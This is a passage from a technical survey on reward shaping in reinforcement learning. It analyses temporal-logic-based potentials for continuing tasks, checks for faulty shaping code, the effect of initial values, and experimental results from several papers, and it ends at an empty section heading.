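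The table compares what the two translations cover. An environment is weakly communicating if, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, every state can be reached from every other under some policy.

| Formula | Kazemi and colleagues, communicating | Kazemi and colleagues, weakly communicating | Le and colleagues, any finite environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| □◇m | yes | yes | yes |
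| ◇□¬d ∧ □◇m | yes | yes | yes |
| ◇m | yes | no | yes |
| □¬d ∧ □◇m | no | no | yes |

The wider coverage makes learning harder. The product is generally not communicating, so Le and colleagues cannot rely on the usual average-reward algorithms and instead use a simulator to solve a sequence of discounted tasks. Round k uses the discount factor 1 − 1/k, aims for an error of at most 1/k and may fail with probability 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. Nobody can know in advance which round that is, and earlier work has shown that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy within a fixed time for these objectives. The contribution is theoretical and does not show how well the algorithm performs in practice.

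A bounded potential on the product with this machine preserves every policy's gain, as before. But each round of the algorithm is a discounted task, so the shaping reward has to use that round's discount factor. A shaping wrapper with its discount factor fixed at 0.99 would be correct only in round 100.

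## Temporal-logic shaping for continuing tasks: theorem and experiments

The translations above turn a formula into the reward itself, but a formula can also serve as advice for a task that already has a reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward for each piece of trash it finds, and trash tends to appear near people. "Always keep the human visible" is then a useful hint, but a robot that always followed it would let trash pile up elsewhere.

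In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) turn such advice into a potential for a learner that maximises average reward. They call their shaping framework the first for this setting, although Dai and Walter had published the gain-preservation proof for potentials on states in 2019. Jiang and colleagues add a potential that also depends on the action, a theorem for this potential, and a way to compute it from a formula.

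### From a formula to a potential

The advice must be a safety formula. Jiang and colleagues translate it into a deterministic finite automaton. They count a run as satisfying the formula if the automaton is in an accepting state at every step, so "accepting" means that no violation has occurred so far.

They then form the product of the environment and the automaton and look for the almost-sure winning region, the set of state-action pairs after which the robot can still stay in the accepting states forever with probability 1. Finding it requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The usual way is to start with every pair in an accepting state, delete each pair that might lead outside the remaining states, delete states that have no pairs left, and repeat until nothing changes.

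Suppose the advice is □kitchen and the kitchen has three cells in a row. The third cell is by the door, where the floor is so slippery that any action may send the robot into the corridor. The first pass deletes every action in the third cell. The second pass deletes the step from the second cell to the third, because although that step stays inside the kitchen, the robot cannot be sure of remaining there afterward. In the region that is left, the robot can stay in either of the first two cells or move between them.

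The potential is then

Φ(s, a) = C inside the region, and d(s, a) < C outside it,

where C is any constant and d is any function below it, such as minus the distance to the region.

Jiang and colleagues contrast this with the potentials of Camacho and colleagues, which depend only on the state of the reward machine. For the advice about the human, such a potential separates states where the robot can currently see the human from states where it can't. The winning region also excludes positions where the robot can see the human but might lose sight of them whatever it does next.

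### The theorem and its proof

Let Q\* be the optimal average-reward Q-function of the base task, g\* the optimal gain, and a\*(s) the best action in s. The shaping reward is

F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′, a\*(s′)) − Φ(s, a).

The theorem concerns the function Q̂(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a). It states that Q̂ solves

Q̂(s, a) = E[r + F + Q̂(s′, a\*(s′))] − g′,

where a\*(s′) is the action with the largest Q̂ + Φ in s′, and g′ is the gain of the base task's optimal policy under the shaped reward.

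To prove this, start from the Bellman equation of the base task,

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + Q\*(s′, a\*(s′))] − g\*.

Subtract Φ(s, a) from both sides, then add and subtract Φ(s′, a\*(s′)) inside the expectation. The right-hand side becomes

E[r + Φ(s′, a\*(s′)) − Φ(s, a) + Q\*(s′, a\*(s′)) − Φ(s′, a\*(s′))] − g\*,

which is E[r + F + Q̂(s′, a\*(s′))] − g\*. Since Q̂ + Φ = Q\*, the action with the largest Q̂ + Φ is the best action of the base task, as the theorem requires.

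It remains to show that g′ = g\*. The optimal policy takes a\*(s) in every state, so its shaping rewards telescope and leave its gain unchanged, as they do for state potentials.

The proof does not use the formula and works for any bounded Φ, so the theorem holds whether the advice is good or bad.

Other policies do not keep their gain. If a policy π takes an action other than a\*(s), the potentials on either side of that step no longer cancel, and its gain changes by the long-run mean of

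Φ(s, a\*(s)) − Φ(s, π(s)).

The shaped task thus rewards the robot for departing from an optimal action whenever the optimal action has the higher potential, so its optimal policy can be bad in the base task. Jiang and colleagues' learner instead estimates Q̂ and chooses the action with the largest Q̂ + Φ, which is the action with the largest Q\*.

### Acting on the learned value alone

Suppose a robot chooses on every step between cleaning the kitchen for a reward of 1 and cleaning the corridor for 0.8, and always returns to the same state. The advice is to clean the kitchen, which is the correct choice.

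| | Kitchen | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 1 | 0.8 |
| Q\* | 0 | −0.2 |
| Potential Φ | 1 | 0 |
| Shaping reward F | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 1.8 |
| Learned value Q̂ | −1 | −0.2 |
| Q̂ + Φ | 0 | −0.2 |

A robot that acts on Q̂ alone cleans the corridor. A robot that maximises the shaped reward also cleans it, since always doing so has a shaped gain of 1.8. Adding Φ back makes the kitchen the better choice again.

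Forgetting to add Φ reverses good advice when the best action's lead in Φ, here 1, is larger than its lead in Q\*, here 0.2. If the advice had wrongly recommended the corridor, Q̂ would be 0 for the kitchen and −1.2 for the corridor, and acting on Q̂ alone would give the right answer. A programmer who forgets to add Φ could therefore test the code with misleading advice and not notice the mistake.

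A wrapper that changes only the reward can't implement this method, because the learner also needs Φ to choose actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the same rule for discounted tasks, and Bahrpeyma concludes that action-dependent advice has to modify the choice of action rather than the reward.

The problem comes from taking the maximum over actions; action-dependent shaping can leave the average reward unchanged. If F used the potential of the action the robot actually takes next, instead of a\*(s′), the sum would telescope for every policy. The gain would remain 1 for the kitchen and 0.8 for the corridor. The values would still be shifted by −Φ(s, a), so a learner would have to add Φ before comparing them.

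### Replacing the unknown best action

F contains a\*(s′), the optimal action of the base task, which the learner is trying to find. Jiang and colleagues replace it with the action that currently has the largest Q̂ + Φ, so F changes as the learner's estimates change. Bahrpeyma warns that when a potential depends on quantities inside the learner, invariance in the original task does not follow. The warning is relevant here because the action at which F evaluates Φ changes, even though Φ itself is fixed. The theorem shows only that Q̂ is a solution once a\* is known, not that a learner with a changing F reaches it.

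Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Schwartz introduced R-learning, an early version of Q-learning for average reward, in 1993. It keeps an explicit estimate of the gain, but he gave no convergence proof. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, supplied one for a related algorithm, differential Q-learning. After each step it computes

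δ = r − ḡ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where ḡ is its estimate of the gain. It then raises Q(s, a) by αδ and ḡ by ηαδ, with α the learning rate and η a positive constant. Jiang and colleagues build on this algorithm.

With shaping, let a′ be the action with the largest Q̂ + Φ in s′. The update becomes

δ = r + Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) − ḡ + Q̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a).

Now write P = Q̂ + Φ. The terms combine to

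δ = r − ḡ + max P(s′, ·) − P(s, a),

which is the unshaped update for P. Since Φ is fixed, P and Q̂ change by the same amount, and the robot chooses its actions by P. The shaped learner is therefore identical, step by step, to an unshaped learner whose initial values are higher by Φ(s, a). This extends Wiewiora's equivalence to action-dependent potentials and average reward.

The kitchen example confirms this. In the shaped version, with Q̂ and ḡ starting at 0, the first update for the corridor has δ = 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. An unshaped learner that starts from values of 1 and 0 also has δ = 0.8 + 1 − 0 = 1.8.

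Convergence then follows from the result of Wan and colleagues, applied to P. Their conditions are that

- the environment is communicating;
- the solution of the Bellman equation is unique up to a constant;
- the learning rates shrink appropriately;
- the learner updates every state-action pair infinitely often, and no pair too rarely compared with the others.

Under these conditions, P converges to a solution of the base task's Bellman equation, and the greedy policy reaches the best gain.

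This argument needs a single estimate of the gain. Jiang and colleagues write theirs as a function of the current state, as if each state had its own estimate. If code followed that literally, a robot could settle on maximising its next reward and ignoring the future, because every update would be zero if all state values were 0 and each state's estimate matched the best immediate reward there. Wan and colleagues use one number, so the dependence on state is probably a notational slip.

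The proof also covers only the tabular case. In the area-sweeping and cart-pole experiments described below, a neural network replaces the table. The program adds Φ as a fixed term to the network's output, and the network learns the rest. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for nonlinear approximation.

### How long bad advice lasts

The condition on updating every pair matters when the advice is wrong. Suppose the advice favours the corridor, so that P starts at 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the corridor, with ḡ = 0 and η = 1. A robot that always takes the action with the highest value cleans the corridor. Each update there has δ = 0.8 − ḡ, because the value of the corridor appears on both sides and cancels. The values stop changing when ḡ reaches 0.8. By then the corridor's value has risen to 1.8, and more cleaning there will not lower it.

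Trying the kitchen corrects the mistake, because its target is then 1 − 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.0. Softmax exploration chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(value/temperature). At temperature 1, a robot using it would try the kitchen on about 14% of steps. If the advice gave the corridor a lead of 20 instead of 1, the robot would try the kitchen about once in a billion steps.

Jiang and colleagues write that designers can set C and d arbitrarily as long as d is below C, and that the results are not sensitive to the precise values. The theorem allows any values, but a larger gap between C and d means the learner needs more experience to overcome bad advice, so the gap should not be large compared with the differences in Q\*.

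### Is the solution unique?

Jiang and colleagues incorrectly state that Q̂ is the only solution of its equations because they form a "fully-determined linear system". Adding 5 to every value gives another solution, since both sides rise by 5 and the best actions stay the same. In the kitchen example, the values −1 and −0.2 satisfy the equations, and so do 4 and 4.8.

The equations are not linear either, since the best action depends on the values. Fixing a\* in advance makes them linear, but the system is then singular because the next-state probabilities in each row sum to 1. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that average-reward methods typically find values only up to an additive constant, and Wan and colleagues show that the constant depends on the initial values.

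The error does not affect the method, because a constant shared by every state and action cannot change which action has the largest Q̂ + Φ. The error would matter only to someone who uses the absolute values, for instance to compare two separately trained robots.

Solutions can differ by more than a constant if two separate loops both have the best gain. Suppose staying in either of two rooms earns 1 per step and changing rooms earns 0 for that step. One room's value can then exceed the other's by any amount up to 1. Every such solution still gives a policy with the best gain, but the convergence theorem does not cover this case because its second condition fails.

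### Advice that depends on the past

The winning region lies in the product of environment and automaton, so in general Φ depends on the automaton state as well as on s and a. Suppose the advice is "after picking up coffee, stay out of the workshop until you have visited the office". A step into the workshop from the same cell is then inside the region if the robot has no coffee, but outside it if the robot has coffee. A learner that sees only the cell would have the hidden-state problem from the first section.

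Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the potential is not Markovian in general. They restrict their method to invariant formulas, which require a condition on the current state to hold at every step, as in □kitchen. They argue that this is enough because they want an optimal policy for a Markovian base reward. However, the restriction excludes advice about the order of events, and they leave non-Markovian rewards and shaping functions to future work.

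The theorem would hold without the restriction if learning took place on the product state. The proof requires only that Φ is a fixed function of the action and the state the learner sees, so s can be the product state throughout. But because the base reward ignores the automaton, Q\* is the same for every automaton state, and a tabular learner has to learn the same values separately for each.

A less obvious problem is that exploration will eventually violate the advice, and without restarts the robot then stays in the rejecting part of the product for good. The product is therefore not communicating, a problem that Kazemi and colleagues solved by resetting the automaton. The robot can still learn the best policy there because the whole environment remains available. But no pair in that part belongs to the winning region, so any guidance has to come from d.

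To keep the advice active, a designer could return the automaton to its initial state after each violation and include that jump in F. Invariant formulas don't have this problem when Φ depends only on the environment state. For example, a robot that has left the kitchen can go back, and the kitchen still has the higher potential.

### The experiments

Jiang and colleagues compared shaping with plain differential Q-learning and with shielding, which blocks actions that violate the formula. They tested each method with accurate advice and with advice that the best policy has to violate.

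In *continual area sweeping*, a robot cleans a house on a grid and can move up to three cells per step. The learner is an earlier deep-learning method for this task, with differential Q-learning replacing its R-learning update. For the advice □kitchen, the potential is 1 inside the region. Outside it, the potential is minus the distance to the kitchen, plus 1 if the action brings the robot closer. Each cell that needs cleaning gets dirty at a frequency between 1/20 and 1/10, and dirt disappears by itself with probability 0.2 per step. The advice is accurate when only the kitchen gets dirty and inaccurate when some corridor cells do too.

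In the experiment with the advice "always keep the human visible", trash appears at the human's position with probability 0.2 per step. The human wanders between the corridor and one room at one cell per step, and the robot sees up to five cells. When the human is out of sight, the region is unknown and the potential is −6. The learner's state then no longer includes the human's position, so the problem is not strictly the Markov decision process that the theorem assumes. In the inaccurate case, the corridor cells also get dirty.

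In the *continuing cart pole*, a cart earns a reward of 1 for each step in which it balances a pole and stays within 2.4 units of the centre. Jiang and colleagues removed the usual end of the episode, so a cart that drifts away must return on its own. The advice is to stay within the scoring range, which the inaccurate version gives as 2 units instead of 2.4.

In the *6-by-6 grid*, the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal cell. It moves to a random cell after reaching the goal or after 100 steps without success. The advice is to move only down or right, so these actions have potential 1 and the others −1. A fourth method uses a hand-made potential from Ng and colleagues, the negative of the distance to the goal. In the case with inaccurate advice, an agent directly above a wall cannot reach the goal by moving only down and right.

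| Task | Accurate advice | Inaccurate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping, □kitchen | shielding good from the start, shaping soon level, both much faster than plain learning | shaping also learns to clean the corridor, shielding does not |
| Sweeping, human visible | shielding best | shaping best |
| Cart pole | shaping and shielding far ahead of plain learning | shaping ahead of shielding |
| 6-by-6 grid | shielding best, both kinds of shaping similar | shielding misses the best average, both kinds of shaping beat plain learning |

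The sweeping and grid results are averages over 100 runs. Runs lasted 10,000 steps in most of the sweeping tasks, and 100,000 steps in the grid, the cart pole and the sweeping task where trash appeared only near the human.

In that last task, neither shaping nor plain learning reached the optimal average reward. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to softmax exploration, which continued throughout training. A single exploratory move can make the agent lose sight of the human, and finding them again takes time. The curves show the reward during exploration, so we can't tell from them whether the final greedy policy was optimal. Wan and colleagues saw a smaller shortfall in a queuing task, where learners that took a random action 10% of the time levelled off at about 2.6 per step, against an optimum near 2.7.

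The inaccurate sweeping task with the human also shows a practical advantage over shielding. The best strategy is to follow the human in the corridor and keep sweeping there when the human leaves. A designer would like to advise both "keep the human visible" and "stay in the corridor", but a shield for both leaves no permitted action once the human goes into the other room. Jiang and colleagues instead summed two potentials, one for the human and one based on the distance to the corridor. The theorem covers the sum because it allows any Φ.

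The grid is a fairly easy test of robustness to bad advice. If the goal is in the bottom right corner, as the advice suggests, an average trip takes about five steps and the best gain is about 20. A move in the wrong direction wastes two steps, which lowers the value by about 40, while the advice gives an action a lead of only 2. That lead guides the agent before it has found the goal and matters little afterwards. The hand-made potential gives a similar result, so the automatic construction loses little here, though "down or right" already contains most of what a designer would put into a distance.

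The cart-pole experiment used a much stronger potential. Jiang and colleagues multiplied d by 1, 10 and 100 and saw the most improvement at 100, although the base reward is at most 1 per step. This fits poorly with their statement that the precise values do not matter. Plain learning failed in most trials because the cart wandered off and rarely earned any reward, so strong guidance helped. The inaccurate range was also nearly right, and a range that excluded the centre would have been a harder test of the strong potential.

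They find the winning region for the cart by predicting its next position from its current position and velocity, without using the action. A region based only on that prediction gives a potential Φ that depends only on the state, so adding Φ back does not change the choice of action. The cart pole results may therefore provide little evidence about the action-dependent theorem, but they do show that shaping can work with only a rough model of the environment.

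None of the experiments compares shaping with an unshaped learner that starts from higher values. The two are identical in tabular learning, so the benefit measured there would come from good initial values. They can differ with a neural network, where a comparison would show whether keeping Φ as a separate term helps.

### Advice that changes during training

Jiang and colleagues assume that the designer knows, at least approximately, which transitions are possible, and they leave unknown environments to future work. A robot that discovers transitions as it goes would have to recompute the winning region, which would change Φ.

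By the equivalence above, if the program keeps Q̂ and replaces Φ by Φ_new, the values P that guide the robot jump by Φ_new − Φ. This overwrites part of what it has learned. A finite environment has only finitely many transitions to discover, so if Φ depends only on those, the jumps eventually stop. The learner then continues from the table left by the last jump, and the convergence result applies from that point. To keep what the robot has learned, the program can subtract Φ_new − Φ from Q̂ at each change. This leaves P unchanged, but the new advice then has no effect on it.

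Potentials that keep changing are riskier. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an example from discounted learning. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting any reward function into an action-dependent potential that changes over time. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can alter the optimal policy, and suggested reducing the shaping reward during training until it has no influence. Their criticism does not apply to the fixed potentials of Jiang and colleagues.

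The 2025 paper proposes another correction, which adjusts the extra reward instead of the choice of action. According to Bahrpeyma, it uses the learner's value estimates to keep optimal actions tied and all other actions strictly worse. It does not require episodes to end, which would suit continuing tasks. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, it kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier potential-based corrections did not. Its guarantee assumes that training converges to stable policies. Because its formula contains a discount factor, using it with average reward would need a new proof.

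## Telling a broken guarantee from slow learning

Policy invariance concerns optimal policies, which a learner may never reach with finite training. If a robot does badly after a designer adds shaping, there are two possible causes. The shaped task may have different optimal policies from the base task, in which case more training will not help. Or the optimal policies may be the same, as with the misleading advice in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but the learner has not found one yet. The learning curves can look alike, but two quick tests distinguish these cases.

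### Checking logged episodes

The first test needs only recorded episodes. For each one, compute the base return and the shaped return with the learner's own γ, and then

residue = shaped return − base return + Φ(s₀).

If the shaping is correct, the residue is zero up to rounding. If an episode stops at a cutoff and the learner bootstraps there, the last state should keep its potential, so the end term γ^N Φ(s_N) has to be subtracted before checking whether the residue is zero.

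In this example, the corridor has coffee in the left cell, the office in the right cell, the robot in the middle cell and a decoration beside the middle cell. The discount factor is γ = 0.99, and the potentials are Φ(u0) = −0.9 and Φ(u1) = −1, with 0 at both terminal states. The correct version computes the shaping reward F with γ = 0.99, while the faulty version copies the shaping rewards that Toro Icarte and colleagues print for γ = 0.9. Episodes are cut off after 10 steps, and the learner bootstraps at the cutoff.

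| Episode | Base return | Shaped, correct | Residue | Shaped, faulty | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee on step 1, delivery on step 3 | 0.980 | 1.880 | 0 | 2.059 | 0.179 |
| coffee on step 1, still holding it at the cutoff | 0 | −0.004 | 0 | 0.856 | 0.861 |
| decoration on step 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |

In the last row, the residue is zero even for the faulty version, because a one-step episode ends in a terminal state with potential 0, so the discount factor in F has no effect. The log should therefore include long episodes and every kind of ending.

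The size of the residue helps locate the fault. If episodes that end in a terminal state leave a residue of γ^N Φ(s_N), the terminal potential is not zero. A residue that grows with the time spent in one automaton state suggests a mismatched discount factor, as in the second row.

Subtracting the end term also catches code that sets the potential to 0 at a cutoff and then bootstraps. In the second row, that code would give a residue of 0 before the subtraction and 0.904 after it.

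A zero residue doesn't prove that the guarantee holds. The sum telescopes even when the learner's input omits the automaton state, so the designer has to check the input separately. With discounts that vary by state, the end term is Γ_N Φ(s_N), which may never vanish if a run can stay in a state with a high potential.

### Solving a small model

The second test is to solve a model small enough for value iteration, once with the base reward and once with the shaped reward, and check whether the fault changes the best action in any product state. In the corridor, the robot can move left or right, wait, or step aside onto the decoration. The table gives the optimal Q-values in the middle cell.

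| Coffee? | Action | Base | Correct shaping | Faulty shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | left, to the coffee | **0.980** | **1.880** | **9.900** |
| no | wait | 0.970 | 1.870 | 9.891 |
| no | right | 0.961 | 1.861 | 9.882 |
| no | onto the decoration | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| yes | right, to the office | **1.000** | **2.000** | 2.000 |
| yes | wait | 0.990 | 1.990 | **10.000** |
| yes | left | 0.980 | 1.980 | **10.000** |
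| yes | onto the decoration | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Correct shaping raises the value of every action by 0.9 when the robot has no coffee and by 1 when it does, so the best actions stay the same. With the faulty shaping, the robot fetches the coffee but never delivers it, as expected from the mismatched discount factors. Training for longer would only make this failure more consistent.

The comparison should cover the whole set of optimal actions, since two solvers may break a tie differently. The model should also include situations that can expose a fault, such as a safe place to wait, a bad outcome that ends the episode early, and two deliveries that differ in length and reward. As the earlier examples showed, many errors do no harm when every success earns 1 and everything else earns 0.

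If the residue is nonzero but the best actions agree, the fault is harmless in that model, though it may not be in the full task. If both tests pass and the learner sees the full product state, the designer should examine the learning process, starting with the initial values.

### The same shaping with different initial values

The guarantee holds in the earlier example with γ = 0.9 and potentials −0.9 and −1, but a Q-learner that starts with all values at 0 still begins by breaking decorations. In u0, the target of the first update is 0.9 for breaking a decoration, 0.09 for wandering and 0 for picking up the coffee. More wandering does not correct this, because its estimated value approaches 0.9 only from below. No other action looks better than breaking a decoration until the robot reaches the office with coffee by chance.

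If the values start at 2, as in the tabular experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the first target for the decoration is still 0.9, but the first target for waiting is 0.09 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.89. The robot then tries something else after breaking one decoration. The shaping and the optimal policy are the same in both cases.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this dependence on the initial values. If every value starts at Q_init, the first update of an action raises its value when

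r + F > (1 − γ)Q_init

and lowers it when the inequality is reversed. A greedy learner then repeats the action or drops it. Adding a constant k to the potential of every non-terminal state changes F by −(1 − γ)k on each step between such states. A designer can thus move F above or below the threshold without touching the initial values, which are hard to set in a neural network. For a task with a usual reward of r per step, they recommend

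k = r/(1 − γ) − Q_init.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, the shaped learner then behaves like an unshaped one that starts at Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), whatever Q_init was.

Shifting the potentials also removes the need to reward the robot for breaking decorations, which Toro Icarte and colleagues complained about. Adding 2 to their non-terminal potentials gives Φ(u0) = 1.1 and Φ(u1) = 1. Breaking a decoration in u0 then earns −1.1 instead of 0.9, and a learner whose value estimates start at 0 behaves exactly as theirs did with estimates starting at 2. Every return from u0 is 1.1 below its base return, so the ranking of policies does not change.

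#### Why the terminal potential stays at zero

The terminal states must not receive the shift. If they also go up by 2, they share a nonzero potential, which, as shown earlier, acts as a penalty on every step and can make breaking a decoration early better than delivering late. Müller and Kudenko point out that a 2022 method by Sun and colleagues, which adds one constant to all rewards, also omits this exception for terminal states.

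Keeping the terminal potential at zero slows learning, because the last step of an episode has to undo the whole shift at once. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, the shift Müller and Kudenko recommend for Q_init = 0 is −20. Any ending then gives the robot about 20 in shaping reward, whether or not it has reached its goal. Müller and Kudenko compare the last reward with (1 − γ)Q_init too, but an update into a terminal state uses no next value, so the right comparison is with Q_init itself. Their shift then cancels the initial value on the last step as well, and only r/(1 − γ) remains.

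#### What the shift did in experiments

One experiment tested the shift on a gridworld where the agent has 250 steps to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. The reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and initial values of −1, 0 and 1 were each tested with several shifts. For each initial value, only the recommended shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps.

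With a reward of −1 per step, again only one shift helped, and its five runs either converged very quickly or did not converge. Some runs kept returning to a cell where the step limit had once cut off an episode. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to 0 at the limit and expect that enough exploration would eventually fix such runs. That is plausible if the learner does not bootstrap at the limit. If it does, setting the potential to 0 is a mistake, and the shift alone adds 0.95 × 20 = 19 to the target at every cutoff. They do not specify whether the learner bootstraps there, but the residue test would show whether it does.

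Deep Q-learning on two tasks showed the same general pattern over ten runs each. In Cart Pole, where each step of balancing earns a reward of 1, shaping sped up learning with no shift or a positive one, but evaluation scores stayed close to zero with negative shifts. A shift of −100, for example, would give the agent a reward of about 100 for letting the pole fall. In Mountain Car, where each step carries a penalty of 1, only shifts of 0 and −100 produced policies that solved the task reliably, and −100 worked best because it offsets the step penalty.

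Large automata have a related problem. For a positive potential, progress earns a negative shaping reward if the potential rises by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. Suppose the potential is the number of automaton states minus the distance to acceptance, and γ = 0.9. A transition from potential 10 to 11 then earns 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. This is still better than standing still, which earns −1, but a learner whose value estimates start at 0 will rank the transition below actions it has never tried. To avoid this, Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially.

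### Where automated shaping helped

These results make the mixed record of potentials computed from reward machines easier to interpret. In their 2019 experiments, Camacho and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning with a method that learns one Q-function per machine state and updates all of them from every step, with and without shaping. Training switched between tasks from one episode to the next, and each task gave a reward of 1 on completion. They regularly paused training and measured the base reward as a fraction of the best possible, which is the right quantity to plot. Toro Icarte and colleagues later repeated the comparison with more algorithms. One of these uses counterfactual experiences, updating a single Q-function as if each step had happened in every machine state.

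| Environment and study | Learners with shaping | Runs | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| office, 4 tasks, 2019 | one table per machine state | 30 | faster learning |
| Minecraft-like grid, 10 tasks, 2019 | one table per machine state | 30 | faster learning |
| water world, 10 tasks, 2019 | neural networks | 30 | no benefit |
| office, 4 tasks, 2022 | tabular | 60 | helped Q-learning and counterfactual updates, hurt the hierarchical method |
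| Minecraft-like grid, 10 tasks, 2022 | tabular | 60 (10 maps) | helped the same two methods, not the hierarchical one |
| water world, 10 tasks, 2022 | neural networks | 20 (10 maps) | worse for all three methods |

In the water world, the agent steers a ball around a box and must touch other moving balls in a given colour order. Both groups found the lack of improvement there surprising or left it unexplained.

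A broken guarantee is an unlikely cause. The learners and the shaping used the same γ of 0.9 and the terminal potentials were 0, so shaping should preserve the optimal policies in the water world as it does in the grids, if the code handles any time limits correctly. But the water world used a different learner, deep Q-learning, which has no guarantee of reaching an optimal policy, with or without shaping.

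A more specific explanation is the difference in initial values. The tabular learners of 2022 started at 2, but an untrained network usually starts near 0. Müller and Kudenko sampled untrained networks for Cart Pole and mostly found values between −1 and 1. With Φ = −v and values near 0, progress through the machine initially earns about 0 and staying put earns a little more, so the first updates favour standing still. This is a conjecture, since Wiewiora's equivalence is exact only for tables. Repeating the water-world runs with the non-terminal potentials shifted upwards would be an easy test.

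The construction also applies to fewer tasks than the guarantee, because it works only when rewards depend solely on events. This excludes the simulated running robot in the 2022 experiments, whose reward includes a penalty for the force it applies to its joints.

### The *RECREG* ablations

The discount factors in *RECREG* suggest that its potential-based shaping is not another case of slow learning, although it looks like one. The method trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy for safety, and the backup takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky. The automaton accepts exactly the runs that have violated the safety formula. The backup policy minimises a cost C, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

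The ablations use one gridworld and an automaton with 22 states. They replace the backup policy's cost by

C′ = C + γv(q′) − v(q),

where q and q′ are successive automaton states. One version computes v by value iteration over the automaton, so that v is higher closer to a violation. The other, called cycle-based shaping, sets v to the length of the shortest path back to the initial state, with v = ∞ in the violating states.

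In the model-free version of *RECREG*, the value-iteration potential made learning slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy, while the cycle-based potential made learning more stable and led to an optimal one. In QL-λ, a Q-learner that subtracts a penalty for violations from its reward, both potentials destabilised learning, and the policy collapsed to the safest one available.

#### Did the guarantee apply?

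The backup policy uses eventual discounting, with a factor of γ in violating states and 1 everywhere else. The shaping uses γ throughout. On every step into a non-violating state, this mismatch adds a standing cost of

−(1 − γ)v(q′).

The cost is negative, so a policy that minimises total cost can lower it by spending time where v is high. With the value-iteration potential, this comes close to violating the policy-invariance guarantee.

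For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and two safe policies start in the same state. One stays in an automaton state with v = 0.8, next to a violation, and the other stays in a state with v = 0.2. After T steps, their shaped costs are 0.8 − 0.008T and 0.2 − 0.002T, plus the same constant. After more than 100 steps, the policy that stays next to the violation has the lower shaped cost, although neither policy has violated anything.

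The one-step updates have no fixed point in this situation. The discount is 1 in the state with v = 0.8, so each update for staying there lowers the estimate W by 0.008. The estimate can keep falling as long as training continues, which might well look like instability.

Cycle-based shaping has the same mismatch, so it rewards time spent far from the initial state. Its infinite potential in the violating states also breaks the requirement that Φ be bounded. If the code substitutes a large finite number, the agent receives a large immediate penalty for entering a violating state, and that penalty could be what helped.

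The guarantee therefore did not cover the backup policy with either potential. Replacing γ by 1 outside the violating states would remove the standing penalty but not the end term, because a safe run would never be discounted and the potential of the state where it settles would stay in the return. Whether the guarantee covers QL-λ depends on its discount. If QL-λ discounts by γ on every step, the shaping terms from the value-iteration potential telescope and only the end of the episode needs care, but the guarantee still fails for the infinite potential.

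These results are thus weak evidence for or against correct shaping. Learning curves alone cannot show that the mismatch caused the suboptimal policy. Another mode of *RECREG* already uses the exact transition probabilities, so one could solve the gridworld with both costs and compare the safest actions.

The same ablations include a clear case of slow learning. Without counterfactual experiences, both algorithms converged slowly, and the model-free version of *RECREG* was less safe because its backup policy improved more slowly. Counterfactual experiences add data without changing any reward, so removing them cannot change which policy is optimal.

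### Rewards that give up invariance

Some designers want the optimal policy to change. In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng consider tasks that a robot may be unable to finish, such as delivering coffee and mail to an office behind a blocked door. They want the robot to complete as much of the task as it can.

If a task cannot be completed and only completion earns a base reward, every policy has a base return of 0. Correct potential-based shaping then gives every policy the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), so a policy that fetches the coffee scores no higher than one that breaks a decoration. A learner that makes no progress on such a task shows neither slow learning nor a broken guarantee, because partial success earns no base reward.

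Kwon and colleagues instead reward a transition from q to q′ with

max{0, d(q) − d(q′)},

where d measures the distance to acceptance and gives more weight to transitions that few combinations of events can trigger. The reward is 0 if the automaton can return from q′ to q, which prevents the robot from collecting it in a loop. It is not potential-based. It contains no discount factor, it never takes anything back, and it replaces the base reward instead of adding to it. A second version also penalises staying in the same automaton state.

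This reward can give an unfinished task a higher return than a finished one. In the paper's example, a robot has 25 steps to collect two flags, and γ = 0.9. One policy collects the blue flag on step 10 and runs out of time before reaching the orange one, for a return of 0.9⁹ = 0.387. Another collects the orange flag on step 16 and the blue one on step 20, for a return of 0.206 + 0.135 = 0.341. With a base reward of 1 for completion, the returns would be 0 and 0.135, and potential-based shaping would preserve that order.

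The adaptive part of the method corrects this during training. If too few episodes succeed, the algorithm adds a constant θ to the distance of every automaton state, except for states closer to acceptance than the current policy has reached. Reaching the next level of progress then earns θ more. With θ = 100, the second flag is worth 101 and the policy that finishes has a return of 13.85. In this example, any θ above about 0.35 would reverse the order.

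#### What the theorem promises

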